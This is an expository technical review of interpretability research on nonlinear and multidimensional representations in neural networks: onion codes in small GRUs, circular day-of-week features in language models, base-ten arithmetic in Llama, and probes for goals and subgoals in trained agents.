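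Combining the projections does not help a probe trained with the standard loss. The tokens are random, so the symbols are interchangeable. Because the loss is also convex, averaging a probe over all ways of renaming the symbols cannot increase its loss. The best probe therefore scores each symbol k as αx_k plus a constant shared by all symbols. The class means differ, so the equal-means theorem does not apply, and making α positive can lower the loss slightly. But the probe then always predicts the first token, which matches the second only one time in 30, the same rate as chance.

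In Garg and colleagues' terms, the toy model stores its tokens linearly but does not make them linearly accessible, because the vectors for b in second and third place point in the same direction and differ only in length.

### Editing and reading the trained networks

The toy model shows that an onion code can work, but the researchers still had to find out whether the trained GRUs use one. To replace the token at position j, they added

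s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

to the final state, where e_new and e_old are learned vectors for the two symbols and s_j is a learned scale for that position. In the toy model, changing b to d in second place would mean adding 0.4(d − b). In the GRUs, each entry of the state had its own scale, which followed a formula with an exponential and a linear term in j. With 64 entries, 87% of these edits made the network output exactly the intended list. When the researchers fixed the formula's decay factor and linear slope at 1, only 21% did.

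Steering can replace a token in this code by adding a vector, even though linear probes cannot decode it. But the researcher has to know which token is already there in order to subtract it.

The researchers also trained several probes on the final state. The linear probe and a general nonlinear probe, a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), predicted the whole list at once. The onion probe worked in rounds. In each round, it used a small nonlinear classifier to identify the dominant token, then subtracted that token's vector, at a learned scale, from what was left of the state. Another probe was a new GRU decoder that received no feedback. The table gives average success rates over five training runs, in percent.

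| Test | 64 entries | 128 entries | 1,024 entries | 64 entries, trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the list | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 31 | 99 | 89 |
| MLP probe | 4 | 55 | 100 | 95 |
| GRU decoder without feedback | 25 | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| Onion probe | 97 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Swapping position subspaces | 0 | 1 | 100 | 37 |
| Swapping pair subspaces | 1 | 54 | 100 | 95 |
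| Onion edit | 87 | 89 | 94 | 41 |

The linear probe's 1% is almost certainly the share of whole lists it decoded correctly. The scores for the task and the interventions are for whole lists, and a probe equivalent to the network's own decoder scores 98%, about the same as the network's 97% on the task. The paper reports no scores for single positions. In the toy example above, a linear probe would read the first token perfectly but get all three tokens in a list right only when they were the same, which happens one time in 900.

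A probe can get few whole lists right even if it reads single positions fairly well. A million training examples include nearly all possible lists of up to three tokens, and the test lists did not overlap with the training lists, so the test lists must have been almost entirely four to nine tokens long. By a rough calculation, a probe that read each position correctly 43% of the time, independently of the others, would get about 1% of such lists right. To reach the MLP's 4%, it would need to read about 57% of positions correctly. Guessing would give 3% per position, so both probes might have read single positions much better than chance. A researcher who wanted to know whether the network stores the fourth token would need the score for that position.

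Csordás and colleagues go further and say that an onion code is "impossible to decode" without feedback. Their own figures don't support this, because the GRU decoder without feedback recovered a quarter of the lists at 64 entries. Finding the largest token and subtracting it are also ordinary computations, which a deep enough network could in principle repeat nine times internally, though a decoder with that much freedom would have its own problems. The experiments show that the kinds of decoder tested, trained as they were, mostly failed. The toy model gives a reason to expect failure, however good the training, only for linear probes.

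### Larger networks and networks without feedback

With 1,024 entries, every method in the table succeeds, including the onion edit and the onion probe, even though these networks have a separate subspace for each position. The researchers suggest that the edit works because every network starts with its gates open and closes them in order, so giving each entry its own rate of decay can imitate the sharp closures of the large networks fairly well. The success of the onion edit at 64 entries is therefore not enough to show an onion code without the other evidence, which is that the linear methods fail and the gates close gradually and simultaneously.

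There is no clean boundary between small and large networks. The paper's introduction lists 128 entries among the sizes at which networks store tokens in position-specific subspaces, but at that size swapping those subspaces succeeded in only 1% of cases, and swapping pairs in 54%. At 256 entries, the linear probe recovered 89% of the lists, but swapping position subspaces worked in only 18% of cases. A linear probe can evidently recover lists from a state that doesn't divide neatly into one subspace per position.

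The most informative comparison is with networks of the same size trained without feedback. During the output phase, these networks received a blank token at each step instead of the token they had just output, so they could not use that token to peel off a layer. They learned the task perfectly at 64 entries. The linear probe recovered 89% of their lists, and swapping pairs worked in 95% of cases.

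This comparison is a *positive control*, a test of a search method on a network known to contain what the method is meant to find. The linear probe and the subspace search can both find a list in a 64-entry state when the code is suitable, so neither the size of the state nor poor training explains their failure on the networks with feedback.

The researchers argue that onion codes arise because a small network lacks room for a separate direction for each combination of symbol and position. An onion code needs only 30 directions, whereas they count 300 combinations (30 symbols and nine positions make 270). But the networks without feedback learned a mostly linear code in the same 64 entries, so lack of room alone does not force a network to use an onion code. It seems more likely that feedback makes peeling easy and that a small state makes it worth learning. The results at 48 entries fit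 this explanation, because networks with feedback still repeated 95% of lists, while those without it did noticeably worse.

### Magnitude codes in other networks

These results come from one architecture and one very simple task. Csordás and colleagues note that an onion code suits a network that needs its items in order or in reverse order, but does not let it look up an arbitrary item. They suspect that similar codes could arise in other gated networks, in transformers and in *state-space models*, which are newer recurrent designs that some researchers hope will replace transformers. They did not test any of these, but they argue that large language models also have to fit a great many features into comparatively small activations.

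The closest follow-up, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026), studied an LSTM, an older gated network, that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). Each phoneme changed the network's state less at later positions, as the onion hypothesis predicts, but the direction of the change did not stay fixed. A phoneme's changes at nearby positions were closely aligned, while those at distant positions were almost perpendicular.

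They therefore proposed a *spiral* code, in which a phoneme's vector both shrinks and rotates as its position advances. To compare it with the onion code, they edited single phonemes in the state and checked whether the network produced exactly the intended sequence. When the edit turned a real word into an invented one, the onion formula succeeded in 63% of cases and the spiral formula in 72%. Swapping a separate subspace for each position never worked. Adding rotation to a version whose scales could only shrink raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding the same rotation to the original onion formula lowered it from 65% to 62%, so the benefit did not come merely from having more parameters.

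Momeni and colleagues also found that edits failed more often when the intended sequence was unlike English. Excluding targets that contained a three-phoneme sequence absent from training raised the spiral formula's accuracy from 72% to 87%, although the unedited network could repeat all of the targets correctly. An intervention can apparently fail partly because of the intended output, even when the hypothesis about the code is roughly right. However, they studied only one trained network and do not expect the same code in networks of every size.

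The evidence from state-space models is more indirect. In Mamba, a state-space model, a gate computed from each token sets how much of that token enters the state. According to *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), a high gate value nearly resets the state in favour of the new token, and a low value preserves the existing state. This gate is much like the GRU's update gate, so Mamba has a mechanism that could produce an onion code. But *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites findings that a token's influence on Mamba's state decays exponentially with distance, which would give the latest token the largest magnitude. A code of that form would suit repeating a list backwards.

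An earlier state-space model, S4, shows the opposite tendency. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (Morita, 2025) reports that S4, when trained to detect whether a given number had appeared in a list, was most accurate for numbers from the start of the list. An LSTM trained on the same task was equally accurate for all positions. We would expect better memory for early items if they had the largest magnitudes, but it could have other causes, and the task did not require the model to remember the order.

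Transformers have less need to store a sequence this way because they can attend to a stored history of earlier inputs and receive position information separately, as Momeni and colleagues point out. They might still encode other things by magnitude. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares linear probes trained on whole activations, on activations rescaled to length one, and on the length alone, in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Probes trained on the rescaled activations worked about as well as those trained on the originals, while probes trained on length alone were close to useless.

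This is good evidence that the length of the whole activation does not encode the concepts tested, but the same tests would not detect an onion code, which depends on the relative sizes of the parts that make up an activation. In the toy model, a + 0.4b + 0.16c has a length of about 1.09, and so does any reordering of the three tokens. A probe given only the length could not recover their order, and rescaling the state would leave the ratios between the layers unchanged.

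A perturbation study has the same limitation. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, changed either the magnitude or the direction of a language model's activations, moving them the same distance in both cases. Changing the direction did up to 43 times more damage to the model's next-word predictions, but changing the magnitude did more damage to its grammar. At one setting, changing the magnitude lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement by about 20 percentage points, while changing the direction lowered it by less than 2. Magnitude clearly affects how these models perform, but the experiment does not show that they store separate items at separate scales, and the pattern was different in models with another type of normalization.

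Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, describe a search method that resembles peeling. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, and it normally chooses them all in one step. Their version picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. They report that it recovers meaningful features in vision-language models that ordinary sparse autoencoders miss. This suggests that some useful features in larger networks are hard to read in a single linear step, though not specifically that those networks use onion codes.

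None of these studies demonstrates an onion code in a transformer or a state-space model, so the GRU result is weak evidence about large language models. Lee and colleagues count the GRU result among the counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis.

### What the failed probe would have implied

The final state of a GRU with 64 entries stores the list, although the linear probe fails to recover it. The network's behaviour shows that the information is there, and the final state is the only place it could be. The labels are the tokens that the network has to output, and the control networks show that the probes work at this size. The remaining explanation for the failure is that the network does not store the list linearly. A researcher who had only the final state and the linear probe's results would naturally conclude that the network stores at most a fragment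 of the list, and the MLP's 4% would seem to confirm this, since a nonlinear probe had also failed.

A defender of linearity could correctly reply that the labels are the problem. In the toy model, the projection x_k is a weighted count of symbol k, with weights of 1 for an appearance in first place, 0.4 for second and 0.16 for third. A linear probe can read this quantity exactly, and the 30 counts together determine the list. This is similar to Wattenberg's point about distance and squared distance. But nobody would think of using such a label without already knowing the code, so the researcher faces the same practical problem whichever premise is wrong.

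Whether a token is linearly readable also depends on when the probe is applied. The GRU's output layer is linear, so every token becomes linearly readable at the step when the network outputs it. The probes failed because they were used to read the whole list before the network had removed any layers. This supports a limited version of the argument that a network can use only what it can read linearly: the item the network is about to use may be linearly readable even if the items it will use later are not.

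A recurrent agent might store the rooms it intends to visit in an onion encoding. A linear probe would then find the next room but not the third, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent plans only one room ahead, although its state contains the whole route. Probing again after each room would find the later destinations in turn, but would not show whether the agent had stored them from the start or chosen them along the way. To find out, the researcher could edit the third room in the initial state, as was done with tokens in the GRU experiments, and see whether the agent's route changed when it reached that point.

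The researchers discovered the onion code by looking at how the network writes to its state, not by using a more flexible probe. Nanda similarly found the clue in the Othello network by looking at a single neuron. The researchers built the onion probe afterwards, based on what they had seen in the gates. GRUs are unusually easy to inspect this way because the gates are explicit parts of the design and, with only 64 entries, fit on a single plot.

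## Days of the week on a circle

The onion codes came from small networks trained on an artificial task, but large language models trained on ordinary text also contain features that have no single direction. The best-known example is the day of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days in order around a circle in activation space. In Mistral, moving the activation around the circle changes the model's answers to calendar questions. This is a much milder counterexample than the onion code, because a linear probe with two outputs can still recover the position on the circle.

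### What makes a feature multidimensional

Anyone can list two features side by side and call the pair a two-dimensional feature, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that excludes mere pairs. They define a feature as a function that gives each input in some set a vector of numbers. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of that vector splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

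- The feature is *separable*, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). The latitude and longitude of place names might come close to this.
- The feature is a *mixture*, meaning that b stays at zero on some share of the inputs, and the values on those inputs do not overlap with the values on the rest. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own axis and only one breed came up at a time.

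If no rotation and shift can do either, the feature is *irreducible*. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible for two reasons. Their coordinates are not independent, since knowing cos θ leaves at most two possible values for sin θ. Also, no straight line contains more than two of the points.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between a and b under any rotation. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, so despite its name, the index is high when a feature is hard to separate. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that any one projection can place near zero. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that both scores describe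 how the activations are distributed, not what the network does with them.

### How clustering found the circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for such features without guessing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few learned directions. Two directions can span the plane of a circle, but both would be active at almost every point. Training penalizes the autoencoder for each active direction, so it tends to learn many directions that point to different parts of the circle, with neighbouring ones nearly parallel.

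The researchers therefore grouped directions by the cosine of the angle between them, expecting each circle's directions to end up in one group. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted them along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. They found circles for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, which changes the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

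The two indices were moderately good at picking out these circles. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th on a score that combined the two, but combining them differently moved the months down to 105th. Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few interpretable features of this kind. Such features may be rare, most may have more than two dimensions, or the method may miss them.

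### What one direction can read from a heptagon

Suppose the days form a regular heptagon. We number them from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and place day k at the angle θ = 2πk/7, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ.

A linear probe can pick out a single day. Projecting the seven points onto Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative values for the other four days. Any threshold between 0.62 and 1 therefore separates Tuesday from the rest. The same method works for every other day, so a probe with seven classes can identify the day perfectly.

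A probe that has to read the day's number from one projection does much worse. The best formula, by least squares, is

3 − cos θ − cot(π/7)·sin θ

where cot(π/7) is about 2.08. It gives these values:

| Day | True number | Best linear reading |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.2 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.0 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.8 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.2 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.0 |

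The numbers 0 to 6 have a variance of 4. The readings have a variance of (1 + cot²(π/7))/2, or about 2.66, so the formula explains about 66% of the variance. It would explain 63% for the twelve months and about 61% for very long cycles. The fit is imperfect because a projection onto any line returns gradually to its starting value over one trip around the circle, while the day's number keeps rising until it drops suddenly from 6 to 0.

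A straight line also can't separate the days by every yes-or-no label. It can separate the weekend from the other days, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. For that label, the best line gets five of the seven days right, one more than always answering "no".

A probe with two outputs, for cos θ and sin θ, avoids most of these problems. The 66% figure also applies only to the plane of the circle. The average activations for the seven days can span up to six dimensions, and if they do, some linear formula can assign them any seven values, including 0 to 6. A probe trained on the whole activation might therefore recover the day's number from the dimensions outside the circle, unless noise obscures it.

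A probe for "weekend" would work on the heptagon even if the model had no separate feature for weekends, so a probe's success doesn't show that such a feature exists. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, makes the same point about a toy code in which a linear probe could predict "red", although the code is better described without a "red" feature.

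### Olah's reply

Chris Olah responded to the work on circles in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary notes. He wrote that his team's earlier definition of a linear representation had treated two claims as one: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that a network represents several features together by adding their vectors and a more intense feature by scaling up its vector.

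Olah considers the second claim much more important. Most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, but he thinks researchers are "back to the drawing board" if features do not add and scale. A circular feature can do both. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the centre, the meaning stays fixed along the ray, and the distance from the centre gives the intensity. An onion code breaks the scaling rule, because shrinking a token's vector moves the token to a later position in the list.

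Engels and colleagues agree in a footnote to the later version of their paper, where they call their features linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

Olah also argues that probing for one predefined property still works, because that property corresponds to one of the rays. This is true of "it is Tuesday", but not of every property of a circular feature. In the heptagon, no ray corresponds to an ordinary property like how far the week has advanced.

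In his note for Anthropic, he also asks when a circle should be treated as one feature rather than a set of one-dimensional features that occur together. He suggests looking at whether the circle is continuous. If a model represented midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single feature.

### Moving a model around the circle

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked three models questions such as what day is two days after Monday. The questions paired every day with every interval from one to seven days, and every month with every interval from one to twelve months.

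| Model | Weekday problems correct (of 49) | Month problems correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right. GPT-2 therefore has the circles but cannot solve the problems, so there is no evidence here that it uses the circles.

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers reduced the activation at the day's token to its five main components, then trained a linear probe to predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle from them. To change Monday to Thursday, they set the activation's position in the probe's plane to Thursday's point on the circle. They replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts, in case the model also stored the day somewhere else.

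In early layers, this edit shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about Thursday. It usually worked better than copying in all five main components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token. In another experiment, the researchers placed Mistral's activation at many points inside and outside the circle, and its answer depended on the point's angle.

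Editing also worked in the plane that the autoencoder had found without labels. After edits in this plane at layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored 2.01 higher than the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the task. When the researchers used the same two planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a difference of 2.32, but the fitted plane had almost no effect.

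Engels and colleagues summed up these results for the ICLR conference as "the circle is causal". The interventions do show that later layers read the day from this plane. In their paper, they go further and present the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. The evidence for this is weaker, because the main edits moved the activation from one day's point to another's. These edits would change the answer in the same way if the model first identified the day and then found the answer by a method that didn't use the circular arrangement.

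### Adding in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a method in Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the Llama model in the earlier experiments. Asked for the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B appears to number the months, add 8 and 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February, rather than start at August's point on the circle and rotate half a turn.

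Interchange interventions on learned subspaces first showed where the calculation happens. At the final token, just before the feedforward part of layer 18, replacing the day or the interval in one weekday question with that from another changed the output as predicted in more than 98% of cases. Just after the feedforward part, replacing the answer worked about as well. The model therefore combines the day and the interval there.

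They then used a circular probe like the earlier one and found the circle at the day's own token across the layers, but they could not reliably find a circle of answers at the final token until layers 22 to 25. This failure is fairly good evidence that the circle of answers is absent from the final token in earlier layers, because the probe's success at the day's token serves as a positive control. The evidence would still be weak on its own, since the search covered only the five main components of the activation.

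The stronger evidence comes from swapping activations between calendar questions and plain sums. Three months after June and nine months after December are both September, so a model that rotated a circle should represent the two answers alike, while a model that adds should represent them as 9 and 21. When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation from month questions into addition prompts, the model output the corresponding sum in over 60% of cases, counting some in which the output was 100 too high. The swap distinguished 9 from 21 and never made a month's name more likely. Even for month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the swap produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

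The reverse swap also worked. Copying from "6+8=" into any month question should produce February. Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, this rate was about the same as the model's accuracy on comparable questions without a swap.

The model does use circles for these sums, but their lengths come from decimal notation. On a circle of length T, the number n has the angle 2πn/T. Using linear probes with sine and cosine outputs, trained only on addition, the researchers found circles with lengths of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle of length 10 encodes the last digit, and the one of length 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even. The researchers could use these circles to steer the model's answers to calendar questions, but they had to make the steering vectors ten times their natural size, which suggests that the circles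 do not fully control the answers.

In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's feedforward neurons, perform most of the addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The model's mistakes also fit this account. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was larger and the model had to return to the start of the year. If the model rotated a circle, passing December should not lower its accuracy. However, questions with larger sums also tend to have longer intervals, which could explain part of the difference.

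The evidence is less consistent for weekdays than for months. The results of swapping weekdays and sums made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers chose these numberings after seeing the results, and they do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They also did not determine how it converts a sum back into a day or month. They studied only one model, so Mistral 7B might still rotate its circle.

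For this one Llama model, the new results contradict the idea that it calculates by moving around the calendar circle. They are consistent with the earlier interventions, which changed the activation at the day's own token in early layers. If the model reads the day from that point on the circle, converts it to a number and adds, then moving the point changes the answer as Engels and colleagues observed.

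Even in small networks trained only to add numbers and take the remainder, placing the inputs on a circle doesn't determine how the network adds them. The proposed "clock" method adds the two angles, while the proposed "pizza" method adds the two points as vectors. The resulting vector points halfway between the two inputs or in the opposite direction, and it gets shorter as the inputs move apart, so later layers need more computation to extract the sum. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines networks that earlier researchers had assigned to different methods, finds the vector-adding pattern in both kinds, and argues that the clock does not arise naturally in practice.

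### Seven spokes

Engels and colleagues also found that adding "very early" or "very late" before a day in Mistral's input moved the activation slightly towards the previous or the next day. This is the kind of continuity between days that Olah had asked about. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested this continuity further, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the model represents the days as seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

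They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days. Using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the activation at the day's token along this curve in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each day and large between days, so the output changed in a series of jumps. Small movements along the curve affected the later layers 3.7 times as much between days as at the days. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral and only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. In Llama and Mistral, the regions of low sensitivity extended outward from the curve like the spokes of a wheel.

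Low sensitivity is suggestive because earlier studies found it around the activations that occur in normal use, but Gupta and colleagues warn that it may not be a reliable sign. They also found that scores for the names of the days accounted for a substantial part, but not all, of the pattern. So they looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between the days.

Points between neighbouring days on the circle do not seem to represent the time of day. When the model read sentences that combined clock times with days, 99.8% of the variation in its activations between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, the time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation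 halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a separate "late–early" direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation inward along one day's spoke rather than into the gap between the two days. When the two days were equally likely, the average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence gave one day as certain. This fits Olah's idea that distance along a ray represents intensity. The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart, because the spokes of neighbouring days are too close together to separate cleanly.

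In ordinary web text, most of the days' apparent spread into the gaps between them came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. The researchers found this by taking 32,799 excerpts that ended in the name of a day and replacing the day with each of the other six. Subtracting the shared shift reduced the typical scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

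These results conflict directly with the suggestion that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the small shifts towards neighbouring days, but found no sign that the model uses them to predict the time. Moving from one day to another still changes the answer. When they did this on weekday arithmetic, intervening at the day's token in layers up to 14, the model gave the correct new answer about 70% of the time.

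The gaps between the days also make it less clear that the feature is irreducible. Under the strict definition, seven isolated points on a heptagon form a mixture, because a line can pass through Monday's point and miss the other six. Engels and colleagues use degrees of reducibility because real activations are blurred, and they note that filling the gaps would lower the mixture index. Days of the week may be unusually well suited to separate states, since there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a feature that varies continuously, such as colour, would behave the same way.

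### Goals with more than one coordinate

An agent may well represent a goal with several coordinates. If it encodes the bearing of its destination on a circle, failing to find a single direction for the bearing is very weak evidence that the agent has no destination. It would be better to probe for the sine and cosine of the bearing, or to train one probe for each possible destination. If those probes also failed, a circular code would no longer be a good explanation for the failure.

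Suppose the better probe reveals seven destinations in a ring. The ring alone does not show that the agent uses it, as GPT-2's circles illustrate. If moving the activation from one destination's point to another's sends the agent to the new destination, that is good evidence that it uses the ring. The goal attribution does not depend on how the agent plans its route. But the experiment would not show that the agent can pursue a place between two destinations. An activation halfway between their points might send it to one or the other, or disrupt its behaviour.

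A network might also represent the same goal differently at different stages of a computation. Just after layer 18, Llama-3.1-8B has an internal state that determines the answer "February", but a probe for the circle of months fails there because the state represents the sum 14. If an agent converted its destination into an intermediate quantity before choosing an action, a probe for the destination could fail in the same way at the layer where the agent was using it.

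## Searching trained agents for goals, subgoals and plans

Researchers have also searched trained agents for representations of where the agent is heading, which subgoal it is working on and what route it plans to take. Linear probes worked well in some of these searches and badly in others. Even a successful probe may show only that the network encodes the location of a goal object, which is much weaker than showing that the agent pursues the object.

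### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a map to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, and asked it to walk to a goal one step at a time. The map was a square grid of text symbols, between 7×7 and 15×15 cells, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for walls. The model chose an optimal move about 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest.

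The model writes out some reasoning before it chooses a move. The researchers recorded activations just before this reasoning, at tokens that come after the whole map, and trained probes to reconstruct the map from those activations. Each probe received an activation and the coordinates of one cell, and had to label the cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or, for smaller grids, outside the grid. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and an MLP 75.7%. The researchers took this as a sign that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly.

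The design of the linear probe could explain its failure equally well. Its score for each label has the form

w·h + p·x + q·y + b

where every label has its own w, p, q and b. Now take an open cell midway between two walls in the same row. All three cells come with the same h and y, and the x of the middle cell is the average of the other two. Each label's score for the middle cell is therefore the average of its scores for the two ends. If "wall" has the highest score at both ends, it also has the highest score in the middle, so the probe can't label all three cells correctly, whatever the activation contains. More generally, each label can fill only one convex region of the map, while real walls tend to run around the edge and in scattered pieces inside.

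This linear probe would fail even if the model had a separate direction for the contents of every cell. Li and colleagues avoided the problem in Othello by training a separate probe for each square, and the same approach would give a fairer test here.

When the label was the number of steps to the goal, which doesn't require coordinates, linear probes did about as well as MLPs. The linear probe explained 42% of the variance before reasoning and 47% after, compared with 40% and 36% for the MLP, though the MLP's average error was somewhat smaller both times. Larger grids have longer paths, so the probes may have estimated the distance partly from the size of the grid. Still, this comparison isn't evidence that the model encodes distance nonlinearly.

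The MLP's 75.7% is also hard to interpret because the researchers give no baseline. An MLP can learn from x and y alone that the edge of a grid is always wall. If an 11×11 grid includes its outer wall, as the examples in the model's instructions do, this is enough to classify 40 of the 121 cells correctly. In a grid without obstacles, labelling the remaining 81 cells open would be right for all but two of them.

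The results for the goal cell are more informative, because the goal is in a different place in each grid. The MLP's *recall*, the share of true goal cells it labelled as goals, was between 83% and 99%, depending on grid size. Its *precision*, the share of cells labelled as goals that were goals, was low, because it also labelled neighbouring cells as goals. Recall alone means little, since a probe that labelled every cell as the goal would have a recall of 100%. But the cell that the MLP rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on 15×15 grids. Always choosing the centre would miss by about six and a half steps if goals were equally likely anywhere inside the outer wall. The activations therefore contain the goal's approximate location.

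This does not yet show that the model is trying to reach the G. The letter is in its input, and a model told only to describe the map would probably encode the G's location too.

To test whether the model's choices depend on these activations, the researchers made pairs of 7×7 grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that each grid called for a different move. They then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, but only at the map's tokens or at the token just before the answer, according to the main text. Copying all layers at the map's tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other map, so the changed moves there reveal little about how the model encodes the goal.

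The probes had reconstructed the map from other tokens, between the map and the reasoning. There is no evidence that the model uses the information about the goal's location in those tokens. It has no obvious need to, since it can attend to the original map whenever it produces a token.

The researchers also compared the model's moves with the decoded maps. Of the moves that were wrong on the true map, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded one. They interpret this as a sign that the model was pursuing the goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid. But often two of the four possible moves are optimal, so any map that misplaces the agent or the goal will make some mistakes look correct. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were right on the decoded maps, slightly fewer than on the true maps.

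A better test would distinguish the labelled goal from the model's current target. In some grids, the researchers placed a useless key. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. A probe for the letter G would presumably have the same output whether the model was heading for the goal or the key, while the output of a probe for the current target should differ.

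After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of decoding the map fell from about 75% to 60%, while the best decoder's accuracy on the next move rose from 42% to 66% (random guessing would get 25%). This fits the idea that the model converts locations into a choice of move. But the decoder for moves was a small transformer, so its success doesn't show whether the encoding is linear.

### Subgoals in a model that predicts other agents

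In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals in networks trained on recordings of expert agents. In one environment, the experts moved around a 7×7 grid with eight coloured cells and visited the colours in an order set by their task. If we number the colours from 0 to 7, the experts always visited them in pairs (0 then 1, 2 then 3, 4 then 5, or 6 then 7), and each pair was a subgoal. A six-layer transformer learned to predict what the expert would do and see next. The recordings did not include the expert's task.

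The researchers then trained a linear probe to identify the expert's current subgoal at each time step. Random guessing would get 25%. The probe's accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and jumped to about 50% roughly halfway through the network.

No probe could reach 100% accuracy, because nobody can tell where an expert is going before it has moved, but the ceiling is well above 50%. In the training tasks, an expert that had finished one pair always went on to one of two others, and once it reached the first colour of a pair, the rest of the subgoal was certain. If all the tasks were equally common and both halves of each subgoal took about the same time, an observer who remembered which colours the expert had visited but ignored its direction of movement would name the right subgoal about 71% of the time.

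The linear probe therefore seems to have missed much of the information that would help the transformer predict the expert. The transformer might encode this information nonlinearly, or keep it at earlier time steps and attend to it when needed. The probe's labels might also be a poor match for what the transformer encodes. To predict the next move, the transformer needs the location of the next coloured cell, and the colours are in different places in every run. If it encodes the location and largely drops the colour, a probe for the colour pair will do badly.

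Near the output layer, the probe's accuracy fell when the transformer had trained for more than 100,000 steps. A researcher who looked only at that layer might conclude that longer training had weakened the subgoals, but another experiment points the other way. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a linear *controller* for each subgoal, which changes the activation e to

e + Ue

where U is a learned matrix. With the controllers in the middle of the network, they could make the transformer carry out a sequence of subgoals by switching on one controller after another. This worked on a task with six subgoals, although the training tasks had only three and never combined them in that order. In general, the longer the transformer had trained, the better it did on this task.

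So performance did not fall along with the probe's accuracy, at least on this measure, which concerns the transformer under control and not its own predictions. The last layers probably replace the subgoal with information about the next step because the output requires that information.

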